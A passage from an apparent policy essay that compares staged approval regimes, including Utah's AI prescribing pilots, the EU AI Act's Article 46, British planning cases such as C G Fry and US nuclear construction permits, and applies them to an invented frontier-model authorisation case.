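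The office changed the test for moving between these phases after the agreement was signed. Originally, the pilot could advance once pharmacists had filled 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move. Under the first version, a good record on blood-pressure drugs could in principle have let the software renew, in the second phase, a very different medicine that physicians had hardly checked. The new version prevents this. Utah could make the change by amending the agreement, because the first version had not given Doctronic any permanent rights.

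Physicians objected to how the state had approved the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April and strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board complained that the state had not consulted it and warned that the pilot put residents at risk. The state's response the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Utah continued the pilot but removed two drugs from its list: butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

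The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the staged design in May. Citing articles in medical journals, it argued that human review becomes occasional once physicians have reviewed an initial set of cases. The objection is strong if later cases differ from the early ones. Patients who sign up in the first weeks may be younger or healthier than those who follow, and the company may update its software.

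Utah then let an AI system start a treatment. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering AI-generated prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The patient photographs their face and fills in a medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of physician review, based on the number of patients. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the software issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them every week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month.

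As well as the patient number, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software and the physicians to agree in at least 95% of cases before a pilot of this kind can apply to leave the first stage. The software must also not have missed a single "hard stop", a rule that blocks it from treating certain people, including anyone under 18, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. A company that misses a benchmark stays in the same stage, however long it has been there. A serious injury or a critical system failure sends the pilot back to full physician review.

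The published accounts differ on some details. The office describes two independent physicians approving each early prescription, while HealthDay mentions one. The office also expects the 95% agreement to hold across "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients unless many of them receive several prescriptions. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said that the second stage covers about 500 patients and that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch.

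Even if reviewers find no dangerous errors in the first stage, the true error rate remains uncertain. A common rule of thumb puts the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of cases reviewed, which is 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. The monthly sample is even less likely to catch uncommon errors. If the software issues 200 prescriptions in a month and two are wrong, a physician who checks 20 at random has less than a one in five chance of seeing either.

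Utah accepts this uncertainty partly because the possible harm is small. The most likely side effects of the acne drugs are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the drugs are sold without a prescription. The office says it demands more evidence as the risk rises, and it has kept controlled substances out of every prescribing pilot so far. But John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, thinks AI should not practise medicine alone. He told the Los Angeles Times that such tools would have to meet the same very high standards as humans, and he doubted they could.

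The state responded to the complaint about consultation. The licensing board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office, and Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. The office also plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. The state learned of the board's doubts about Doctronic after that company's agreement was in force, whereas Nolla had to address the board's doubts before treating anyone.

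A company in one of these pilots has almost no protection against a demand for further work. The office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company acquires no property right by taking part. Utah can therefore insist on a missing assessment without waiting for the next stage. California's DMV, by contrast, can suspend a deployment permit only on listed grounds, must offer a hearing, and usually has to give 30 days' notice. Companies accept Utah's terms for a small pilot, but they might hesitate to build a large business on a permission that the state can withdraw without giving a reason.

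### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has an exception that allows a system to be used before its assessment is finished. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or controlling borders, or when it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider does this check itself.

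Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority can allow a particular system to be used in its country while the assessment is still under way. The provider must justify the request on exceptional grounds, which are limited to public security, environmental protection, and the protection of people's life and health or of key industrial and infrastructural assets, so commercial urgency does not qualify. The permission lasts for a limited period, and the remaining procedures must be finished "without undue delay", but the Article sets no maximum in days or months.

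The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system complies with the Act's substantive requirements, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Article 46 therefore postpones the formal procedure without relaxing these requirements, much as the Code of Practice lets a frontier developer submit its Model Report late. This safeguard is difficult to apply because the authority has to decide whether the system complies before the provider has finished the procedure meant to establish that.

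The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If none of them objects, the Act treats the permission as justified. If a member state objects or the Commission has doubts, the Commission consults the country and the companies concerned and then decides. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.

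Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without first getting permission for exceptional reasons of public security, or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during or after the use, without undue delay. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard all results and outputs. This is stricter than any consequence in the California or Utah rules, but it can't undo everything police may already have done with the results, such as arresting someone because of a facial-recognition match.

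These provisions will matter in practice later than planned because amendments made in 2026 delayed the high-risk rules. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many of those products, including medical devices, will follow the exceptions in their own product laws instead of Article 46. The Act also has a separate procedure for testing unfinished systems in real-world conditions, in which an authority's silence can count as approval.

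### Government use in Canada and the United States

When a government department uses AI itself, it is often both the applicant and the approver. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people or businesses. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people affected, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for expert review and human involvement in decisions.

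Under the government's guidance, departments complete the questionnaire twice. They first complete it at the start of the design phase, when the answers can still influence what they build. They complete it again shortly before production to confirm that the results match the finished system. If, for example, a department planned a tool that only sorts applications but built one that recommends refusals, the second assessment should place it at a higher level. The first assessment does not give permission to operate, so the department does not have to reopen any part of it.

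The two-step design works well when a system has changed since the first assessment. It is less useful when the department answers a question wrongly both times, which could happen because the same people may fill in the form. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring departments to publish the final results and to test for unintended bias before production. Systems at the highest impact level also need approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration.

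In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in ways that reflect the expected real-world results and complete an impact assessment. If the agency cannot see the supplier's code or data, it must test the system another way, for example by sending it queries and examining the answers. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt the practices and required them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

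An agency can proceed without meeting the full requirements in two ways. The first is to run a pilot, which must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify and track the pilot, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. As in Utah, part of the evidence comes from use on real people.

The second is a waiver, which lets the chief AI officer excuse a particular system from one or more of the practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. An agency could use the second ground for a system it already depends on, and failures of such systems would do the most damage. The officer must report waivers to the budget office and review them every year, and can revoke them at any time. But the officer works for the agency that wants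 to use the system, and the memorandum, unlike Article 46, does not require the agency to finish the waived work while the system is in use.

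## Can a later gate demand an assessment that an earlier gate left out?

An English builder with outline planning permission has much firmer rights than a company in a Utah pilot or a California testing programme. In disputes over such permissions, courts have had to decide what happens when an authority overlooks an assessment. European and British judges have held that the authority must do the missing assessment at a later gate if legislation ties the duty to assess to the decision it makes there. Without such a duty, new government policy or scientific advice does not entitle the authority to go back on what it approved in principle.

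### Outline permission and reserved matters

Under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, an outline permission is a planning permission, even though the council has yet to approve the reserved matters. In the 1990s, when the first of these disputes arose, those matters could include siting, design, external appearance, access and landscaping. The developer normally has three years to apply for approval of these matters and must start building within two years of the final approval. The council can attach further conditions to that approval, and the developer may have to satisfy ("discharge") some of them before work begins. A large estate therefore passes through at least three gates, and if it is built in phases, the developer goes through the later gates several times.

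In the UK Supreme Court's *C G Fry & Son Limited v Secretary of State* (2025), Lord Sales said that once outline permission is granted, a council may reject a particular scheme at the reserved matters stage, but some development within the terms of the permission must be acceptable on the site.

A 1985 European directive requires projects likely to have significant effects on the environment to undergo an environmental impact assessment before an authority gives "development consent". The directive defines this as the decision "which entitles the developer to proceed with the project". When an authority gives permission in stages, it is not obvious which decision counts as consent. The British government argued that the outline permission was the consent. On that view, a council that forgot the assessment at the outline stage could not require it later.

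### The quarry in *Wells*

The European Court of Justice's *Wells* (2004) concerned Conygar Quarry, which had a mining permission from 1947. In 1984, when the quarry had been idle for years, Delena Wells bought a house on the road that runs through it. A 1991 Act required the owners of dormant quarries to register their old permissions and obtain modern planning conditions before resuming work. In 1997 the Secretary of State imposed 54 conditions on Conygar and left some details to the local minerals authority, which approved them in July 1999. Neither considered whether the project needed an environmental impact assessment, although the area was environmentally very sensitive.

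The Court held that the new decisions together amounted to a new consent, because the old permission would have lapsed without them. It rejected the government's argument that the real decision dated from 1947, long before the directive, and that the new conditions merely regulated a permitted activity.

The judges then considered when the assessment was due. They distinguished a principal decision, which sets the limits of a project, from an implementing decision, which must stay within them. The authority must identify and assess the environmental effects when it makes the principal decision, and should wait until the implementing decision only if the effects cannot be identified earlier. The Court based this rule on the directive's preamble, under which authorities are to consider the environment at the earliest possible stage.

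That rule works well for effects that nobody could have foreseen. It is less clear about effects that the authority could have identified but never looked for, and a developer could argue that the word "only" rules out assessing them at the later stage. In *Wells*, the Court dealt with such failures mainly through its ruling on remedies. Member states must undo the unlawful consequences of a breach of European law, so their authorities must take all measures within their powers to make up for a missing assessment. These can include revoking or suspending a consent while the assessment takes place. The Court left national courts to decide whether domestic law allows this, or whether the person harmed could agree to compensation instead.

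One of the government's two objections to giving Mrs Wells a remedy was that a private person could not use a directive to take away the quarry owners' rights. The European Court of Justice accepted that a directive cannot impose obligations on private parties, but held that the duty to ensure an assessment fell on the state. If the owners had to stop work and wait for the results, that was a side effect of the state's delay in carrying out its duty.

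The government also argued that Mrs Wells had waited too long after the 1997 decision, and that revoking it would breach legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to rely on settled law. The Court rejected this argument because the consent procedure was still unfinished when she wrote to the Secretary of State on 10 June 1999, four weeks before the minerals authority approved the last details. Under *Wells*, a developer therefore has little protection from a challenge over a missing assessment while one gate remains. A neighbour can also enforce the duty to assess, which members of the public cannot do under Executive Order 14409.

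### The multiplex in *Barker*

In the next case, a council had considered requiring an assessment and decided against it. In 1997 a developer applied to the London Borough of Bromley for outline permission to build a leisure complex on the site of the former Crystal Palace. Planning consultants advised that the project was unlikely to need a formal environmental assessment, and the council granted permission in March 1998 without one. The application for reserved matters in January 1999 showed an 18-screen cinema with 4,800 seats and a rooftop car park with up to 950 spaces. Several councillors now wanted an assessment. Their legal adviser told them they could not require one at this stage, and the council approved the details in May.

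The advice was correct under the English regulations, which prohibited granting "planning permission" without any necessary assessment but did not mention approving reserved matters. Diane Barker, who lived nearby and used the park, challenged the decision. The case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which asked the European Court whether the regulations complied with the directive.

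The European Court ruled on 4 May 2006, in two judgments. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, the European Commission complained about the Crystal Palace project, another at White City in west London, and the English rules themselves. The barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers, two of whose members acted for the government, reported that the Court dismissed the complaints about the individual projects because the Commission had not proved them. But the Court found the rules unlawful because they allowed an assessment only at the outline stage. A developer could not start work until the council had approved the reserved matters, so the outline permission and that approval together formed one "multi-stage" consent, and the rules wrongly excluded an assessment from part of the consent procedure.

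In *Diane Barker v London Borough of Bromley* (2006), the European Court of Justice applied the same reasoning. If it becomes apparent at the second stage that a project is likely to have significant environmental effects, the authority must carry out an assessment then. The assessment must cover every aspect of the project that the authority has not yet assessed or that needs a fresh assessment, so examining only the detail that revealed the problem is not enough.

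Neither judgment included an express statement that a late assessment can be required because the need for it was missed earlier. Lord Hope provided one in the House of Lords case *Regina v. London Borough of Bromley ex parte Barker* (2006). He explained that the need may arise because the detailed plans reveal effects that nobody anticipated, or because it "was overlooked at the outline stage". In *Wingfield* (High Court, 2019), Mrs Justice Lang relied on this passage to reject the argument that only previously unidentifiable effects can justify a late assessment.

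Ms Barker won two declarations, one that the regulations had failed to implement the directive and one that the council had misunderstood its powers. The judges did not have enough information to say whether the multiplex had needed an assessment. The question no longer mattered in practice, because the permission had lapsed in 2001 during the litigation and the developer had given up the project.

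The European Court of Justice later considered early assessments that cover only part of a project. Its *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2024), a summary of its case law, describes a dispute over a Belgian quarry of more than 50 hectares. A nature official had allowed the company to depart from the rules protecting plants and animals before another authority decided on the main permit. In 2022 the Court accepted that different authorities may examine different effects at different times. But the partial assessment must not prejudge the overall one, which has to be complete before the final consent. The last authority must therefore still consider the whole project, even after an early favourable finding about wildlife.

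### The 650 homes in *C G Fry*

*C G Fry* concerned an "appropriate assessment", which has stricter consequences than an environmental impact assessment. After an environmental impact assessment, an authority must take the results into account but may still approve a harmful project. The European Habitats Directive, which protects important wildlife sites, requires an appropriate assessment of any project likely to affect such a site significantly. Unless there is an overriding public interest, the authority may approve the project only after establishing that it will not harm the site's integrity. The assessment must leave no gaps and remove all reasonable scientific doubt. Britain put these rules into its Habitats Regulations and kept them after leaving the European Union.

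In December 2015 the council gave the builder C G Fry outline permission for 650 homes, a primary school and other buildings at Jurston Farm, near Wellington in Somerset. The permission had 19 conditions. The company planned to build in eight phases, and in June 2020 the council approved the reserved matters for the third phase, of 190 homes, with ten more conditions.

Two months later, on 17 August 2020, Natural England, the government's nature adviser, published new scientific advice. Water from the area drains into the Somerset Levels and Moors, a wetland at risk from phosphates, which feed organisms that use up the water's oxygen. New housing adds phosphates through sewage and surface water. Natural England advised councils to assess such projects before approving them, and suggested that developers offset any phosphates they added.

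In June 2021 C G Fry asked the council to discharge six of the ten conditions on the third phase. The six conditions covered tree protection, surface water drainage, management of the building work, infrastructure, paths for cyclists and pedestrians, and a building material. The council refused without an appropriate assessment. In a provisional assessment, it estimated the extra phosphorus at 41.19 kilograms a year, with nothing to offset it, and could not rule out harm to the wetland. The Home Builders Federation, which intervened in the case, said there was so little scope for offsetting near the wetland that Natural England's approach was liable to block development there.

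A further difficulty was that the wetland is a Ramsar site, listed under a 1971 international convention on wetlands. The Habitats Regulations covered European sites but not Ramsar sites. Councils were to give Ramsar sites the same protection only under the government's national planning policy. A planning inspector, the High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed with the council that this policy was enough to require an assessment. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the regulations could require an assessment so late in the process and, if so, whether a policy could have the same effect.

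### A statutory duty applies at later stages

The Habitats Regulations require an authority to make an appropriate assessment before it gives "any consent, permission or other authorisation" for a project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site. C G Fry argued that a separate provision limited this duty to the grant of planning permission, including outline permission. Lord Sales, with whom the four other judges agreed, replied that the provision confirms that the duty applies at that stage without excluding it at others. The phrase "other authorisation" naturally covers an approval of reserved matters, or a discharge of conditions, that allows the developer to go ahead.

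He also relied on the purpose of the regulations, which is to prevent harm to protected sites. That purpose would fail if a mistake at the outline stage ruled out any later assessment. The UK Supreme Court held that the duty applies at the later stage whatever the reason for the omission, so an authority does not have to show that it had a good excuse for missing the problem. Lord Sales's examples were oversight, a misreading of the law, and ignorance or misunderstanding of the science. The first section's distinction between forgetting a test and learning something new makes no difference to this duty.

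A late assessment can also cover more than the decision that prompts it. Local Government Lawyer's *Appropriate assessment and multi-stage consents* reports that the Court of Appeal, when it heard the case, held that the assessment must consider the effects of the whole project. If the project threatened a site covered by the regulations, a council deciding on a tree protection scheme would also have to consider the sewage from the houses.

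The Supreme Court did not need to decide this point, because the regulations did not protect the Somerset wetland and C G Fry won on other grounds. It ruled anyway because it had heard full argument and the regulations apply in many other situations. The campaign group Wildlife and Countryside Link (2025), which had intervened in the case, welcomed the ruling for keeping the duty in force throughout the consent process.

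Lord Sales left open whether an authority must make an appropriate assessment at the earliest opportunity. English judges had held in earlier cases that it need not, because the end result is what matters under the Habitats Directive and an assessment just before the project goes ahead can still prevent harm. The European Court has since said that the authority should in principle make the assessment as soon as it can sufficiently identify the likely effects. The question did not affect the outcome in *C G Fry* because the 2020 advice did not exist when the council granted outline permission. The next section covers how far an authority may deliberately postpone an assessment.

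### Policy and new science cannot reopen the principle

C G Fry won because the council had relied on a policy. A council may consider any relevant policy, including one on Ramsar wetlands, before it grants permission, because the developer has no right to build yet. Once the council grants permission, even in outline, the developer has a legal right to build in accordance with it. The Court held that neither government policy nor a change in scientific advice can override that right.

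Lord Sales explained this by how developers pay for projects. The planning system relies on private landowners to build what the public needs, and they will not spend money if an authority can change its mind halfway. A developer can see from the conditions on an outline permission which points are still open, and so how much risk it is taking. In every other respect, the outline permission is full permission to go ahead.

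A council considering a condition may therefore deal only with matters fairly related to the condition's subject. It can reject a tree protection scheme that would not protect the trees, and it may apply a new policy on how best to protect them, but it cannot reject a good scheme in order to achieve something else. The drainage condition was the most closely related to the phosphate problem, since some of the phosphates would travel in surface water. Even so, Lord Sales found that the council could not use the conditions on C G Fry's permission to protect the wetland. Further conditions attached to a later approval must also stay within the scope of the original ones, so a council cannot gradually widen its powers by adding new conditions at each gate.

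The council must still read the permission as a whole. The government's barrister cited a London case in which one condition required homes to be accessible and another required the council to approve the finished land levels. The council approved levels that were inconsistent with full accessibility, and the High Court held that it should have considered the conflict. Lord Sales accepted that decision because both requirements were already in the permission. In C G Fry's case, the council was trying to add a requirement that the permission did not contain.

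After the ruling, a council can still act on new science by revoking or modifying the permission, but it must compensate the developer. The council could not make C G Fry bear the cost of preventing harm to the Somerset wetland by withholding approval of its cycle paths, so the public would have to pay.

### Why the two rulings are consistent

The Supreme Court allowed late assessments under the Habitats Regulations but not under national policy, because only the Regulations gave the council the power to require them. C G Fry's right to build came from planning legislation. The Habitats Regulations are also legislation, and they separately forbid an authority from authorising a project until it has done the assessment, whatever permission the developer already holds. National policy does not have the same force. Planning legislation requires councils to consider policy when they grant permission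 or change its time limits, but gives them no general power to apply it when they discharge a condition.

If the phosphates had threatened a European site, the council would have had to make an appropriate assessment before discharging the conditions, even if the houses, the river and the scientific advice were the same. A bad result could have stopped the third phase. New science can therefore affect a late decision about whether a project should go ahead, but only if a legal duty requires the authority to act on it.

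The distinction between a regulation and a policy has a practical justification, though it may seem arbitrary that the protection of an internationally important wetland should depend on which one ministers chose to write. A developer can read the legislation before it invests and see that the duty applies at every stage, whereas ministers can change a policy at any time without asking Parliament. But a developer can't predict what the science will show, so even a clear statutory duty leaves it with a risk it may be unable to price.

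### The law on Ramsar sites since the judgment

Parliament later turned the policy into the kind of duty that the Supreme Court had found missing. On the day of the judgment, 22 October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers had considered its effect on a planning bill then before the House, according to Parallel Parliament's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2025). The bill became law that December as the *Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025*, and Schedule 5 adds Ramsar sites in England to the Habitats Regulations. An authority must now make an appropriate assessment before giving any authorisation for a project likely to have a significant effect on one of these sites.

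The change took effect on 21 May 2026. 6 Pump Court's *Extension of the Habitats Regulations to Ramsar Sites in England* (2026) explains that it does not apply to projects granted planning permission before 17 August 2020, the date of Natural England's advice. C G Fry's permission dates from 2015, so the company still benefits from its victory. Its solicitors, Clarke Willmott, believe the government drafted the exception with the case in mind. They also say that developers had rushed to get their remaining approvals before the new duty began, because nobody knew when that would be.

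Lawyers have disagreed about how much of the judgment survives now that legislation protects Ramsar sites. The legislation has an exception for older permissions, and the limits on what a council may consider still apply wherever a policy has no statutory duty behind it. TLT's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 52* overlooks the exception and goes too far in calling the judgment "effectively redundant", though that description fits better for outline permissions granted between August 2020 and May 2026. Developers with those permissions can now face a statutory assessment at a later gate, although only a policy protected the wetlands when they obtained them. They have less reason to complain of surprise than C G Fry did, because Natural England's advice was already public.

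### Assessment after construction

An authority may discover the omission only when the project is already running. The European Court of Justice's *Comune di Corridonia and Others v Provincia di Macerata* (2017) concerned two biogas power plants in Italy's Marche region. In October 2011, the company behind one of the plants asked whether it needed an environmental assessment. The region then changed its law to exempt plants below a certain heat output, closed the inquiry and approved the plant in June 2012. The exemption was incompatible with European law, and an Italian court annulled the approval in October 2013. The province assessed both plants after they had started operating and found that they met environmental standards. The municipalities of Corridonia and Loro Piceno challenged those findings.

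Landmark Chambers' *CJEU delivers judgment affirming the approach to regularisation of EIA development* sets out the conditions on which the European Court allowed assessment after construction. National rules must not give companies a way around the duty to assess beforehand, and late approval must remain the exception. The assessment must also cover both the plant's future environmental effects and those since it was completed, so the authority cannot disregard several years of pollution because the plant is cleaner now.

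Opponents of late assessment argue that if an authority can always repair an omission, developers have a reason to keep quiet about a risk until the plant is finished and nobody wants to demolish it. A claimant made a similar argument in a 2009 High Court case held by the National Archives, about works that Quinn Glass had carried out without the required assessment. The claimant said that granting permission afterwards would defeat the directive's main purpose, which is to consider environmental effects before work starts. The councils and the company replied that the law allowed retrospective permission.

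The European Court of Justice had already ruled on such permissions in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008). Irish law let authorities approve unassessed projects retrospectively, even without exceptional circumstances, and gave these approvals the same effect as ordinary permission. The environmental law group ClientEarth describes this as routine regularisation in *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures*. The Court found that the Irish law was contrary to the directive because it gave developers too little reason to apply in advance.

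Before construction, the courts address the worry about delay by keeping early assessment as the normal rule. Lord Hope stressed in *Barker* that an application for outline permission should contain enough information for the council to decide whether the project needs an environmental impact assessment. If it does not, the council must refuse permission. A council that properly assesses a project at the outset can also set conditions that keep the project within what was assessed, and will then not normally need to repeat the assessment. Developers have a financial reason to cooperate, because a late assessment holds up a project after they have paid for detailed designs.

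This answer is weaker once the plant exists. An authority that finds serious harm may have to choose between tolerating it and closing a business that people depend on. The rule that late approval must be exceptional does not make that choice easier. It is therefore best to find an omission before the developer has built anything, while there is still a gate ahead.

### The overlooked biological assessment

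In the invented case from the first section, the regulator authorised training without asking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has now applied for limited release to 100 organisations. A court could use the reasoning in these rulings, although they would not bind an AI regulator.

Suppose the country's AI statute requires the regulator to assess the risk of mass casualties before giving any authorisation for a frontier model. The developer's argument that the regulator could have required the assessment at the first gate would then fail, under the reasoning on the Habitats Regulations. Limited release is an authorisation, so the duty applies again, whatever the reason for the earlier omission. The biological tests would have to come before the 100 organisations received the model. The regulator could not compromise by approving their access now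 and requiring the tests before general release, because it would be giving an authorisation without the required assessment.

A badly drafted statute could produce the opposite result by requiring the assessment only before the training authorisation. The regulator would then be in the same position as Bromley's councillors, who wanted an assessment but were told that the rules did not allow one. Ms Barker overcame the English regulations because a European directive took precedence over them. In a country with no such higher law, the developer might well win.

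If the statute contains no such duty, the regulator might rely on a government policy that all frontier models should undergo biological testing. The outcome would then depend on what the training authorisation had granted. If it approved the model's release in principle and reserved only the loss-of-control tests, *C G Fry* would favour the developer. The approval would cover biological risks, even though nobody had thought about them. The regulator could not reject satisfactory loss-of-control results to force the developer to do the biological tests. If the country's law resembled England's, the regulator could revoke the approval and pay compensation.

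If the first authorisation permitted only training, the developer would have no right to release the model, so the policy would have no such right to override. Its application for limited release would resemble a builder's first application for outline permission, and the regulator could consider biological risks along with every other relevant risk. The invented authorisation fits this reading better, since its stated effect was to allow training. But the developer could point out that the regulator expressly deferred only the loss-of-control tests, which suggests that it regarded the other risks as settled. The regulator could have prevented this argument by stating in the training authorisation that it gave no right to release the model.

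## How much may an early gate leave for later?

In the invented case, the regulator openly postponed the loss-of-control tests, and the developer knew they would be due. Whether the regulator was entitled to postpone them is a separate question. If an early gate could leave every hard question for later, the public would learn almost nothing about safety from its approval, yet the developer would already be spending money because of it. But nobody could approve the first example of a new technology if every question had to be settled at that gate. American, German and English law set different limits on what may be left for later.

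### The reactor at Lagoona Beach

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers were at best noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe to run, but the Commission issued a provisional construction permit that August, on condition that the company later submit a full hazards report showing that the final design was safe.

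Three labour unions challenged the permit. The D.C. Circuit's *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960) quotes the Commission's reply that a construction permit was a step towards a licence and not its equivalent. The appeal judges ruled for the unions, holding that the Commission had to be as sure of safe operation when it allowed construction as when it later allowed the reactor to run.

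In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with two justices dissenting. The Atomic Energy Act required the Commission to make a definite finding of safety before licensing operation, but did not specify what the Commission had to find before permitting construction. The Commission had filled this gap with a regulation, section 50.35, which let an applicant leave out technical information if it explained why, listed what was missing and estimated when it would supply the missing information. The Commission could then issue a construction permit if it had enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of the proposed general type could operate at the proposed site without undue risk.

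Justice Brennan, for the majority, thought the regulation plainly allowed a more tentative finding at the first gate, since the regulation was written on the assumption that information would be missing. He also thought this made practical sense because reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve a problem during construction that had looked insoluble beforehand. Congress's committee on atomic energy had heard about the practice repeatedly and had never proposed changing it.

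Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, noted that the Commission admitted nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. He read the Act as requiring the safety finding before construction. Once a company had spent millions, he warned, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be responsible for an expensive plant that could not be used.

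### Would the money sway the later decision?

Brennan answered that the company was building at its own risk and might never receive an operating licence. The government had conceded that the Commission had no authority to consider the company's investment when deciding whether to let the reactor operate. Before that decision, the safety advisers would have to report publicly and the unions could demand a hearing. If the Commission approved operation, the company would still have to raise the reactor's power in steps. The electricity industry had complained to Congress about the opposite problem, that a company might build a reactor and then be unfairly refused permission to run it.

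Douglas's warning applies even when officials are firm and rational. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion to build and will bring $6 billion in benefits, but a test shows that it will also cause $2 billion in expected harm. Before construction, the project would lose $1 billion, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits should refuse it. After construction, the $5 billion has been spent whatever the regulator decides, and running the plant brings a net gain of $4 billion, so the same regulator should approve it. A standard that demands a fixed level of safety, whatever the cost, avoids this shift. The Commission's standard was meant to work that way, which makes the concession about the investment more than a formality. But officials still have to judge whether the evidence meets the standard, and a finished plant could influence that judgment.

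The later history of American reactors gives some support to both justices. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the quality of the construction. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the plant got its licence within about a year. The second gate forced further inspections but didn't prevent the plant from operating. We can't tell whether the inspections removed the doubt or the investment made regulators more willing to resolve it in the plant's favour.

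The Lagoona Beach reactor, named Fermi 1, began operating in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose zirconium plate blocked coolant, and fuel in two of the reactor's 105 fuel assemblies partly melted. The designers had added the plate late, as a safety measure. The reactor was running at a small fraction of full power, and no abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped from the plant. It restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

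The accident does not show whether Douglas or the majority was right. Douglas predicted that money would distort the licensing decision, and a loose plate is no evidence that it did. There was no release, but a risk can be unacceptable even if the worst does not happen.

### What an American construction permit may leave open

The regulation behind the 1961 case still exists in a more detailed form. According to the text published by FindLaw, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor licensing, may issue a construction permit on incomplete technical information if it makes four findings:

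- The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria and the major safety features.
- Any further information needed to complete the safety analysis can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in the final safety analysis report.
- The applicant has identified the safety features that still need research, and will carry out a programme reasonably designed to resolve the questions about them.
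- There is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the latest date given for completing construction, and that the plant can operate at that site without undue risk.

The regulation does not define what can "reasonably" wait. It is stricter when a safety question still needs research, and requires the applicant to show how it will find the answer and by when. The permit approves the safety of a design feature only if the applicant asks for that approval and the NRC writes it into the permit. An applicant can therefore get a particular feature approved early, but it must give the NRC enough evidence to decide.

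Deferral began as an exception and became normal practice. According to the NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the early "provisional" permits were for applicants who had not submitted everything. Almost none of these permits became final, so in 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission dropped the word "provisional" and kept the test for issuing them. Applicants can avoid the two-step process by seeking a combined licence, which moves more of the assessment to the start. Under the statute reproduced by Justia (2020), this licence covers both construction and operation if the application contains enough information.

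The 2026 proposal follows a May 2025 executive order requiring the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. It would keep the four findings, which have not changed since 1970, but state that an applicant's preliminary safety report is detailed enough if the NRC can make the findings from it. It would also delete wording that could suggest that applicants need a fully developed method for analysing a loss of coolant before getting a permit. Part 53, a separate set of reactor rules published in March 2026, repeats the findings almost word for word in the copy on CustomsMobile.

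The bigger change would let some construction start before the first gate. A company could begin work once the NRC had accepted its application for review, provided the NRC had already approved the design for reuse and someone had already built and operated it. The company could not build the reactor vessel or the cooling system this way. It would again proceed at its own risk, and the work would have no bearing on the licence. *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Power Magazine) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

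A more immediate concern is how thorough the later review will be, since it has more to cover when a permit leaves more open. The 1961 majority relied on the public hearing before operation. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new rules that apply to contested cases announced from 3 December 2026. They keep hearings but impose strict deadlines, usually within an 18-month schedule for a new reactor's operating licence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost many of its most experienced staff.

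### A permit from 2026

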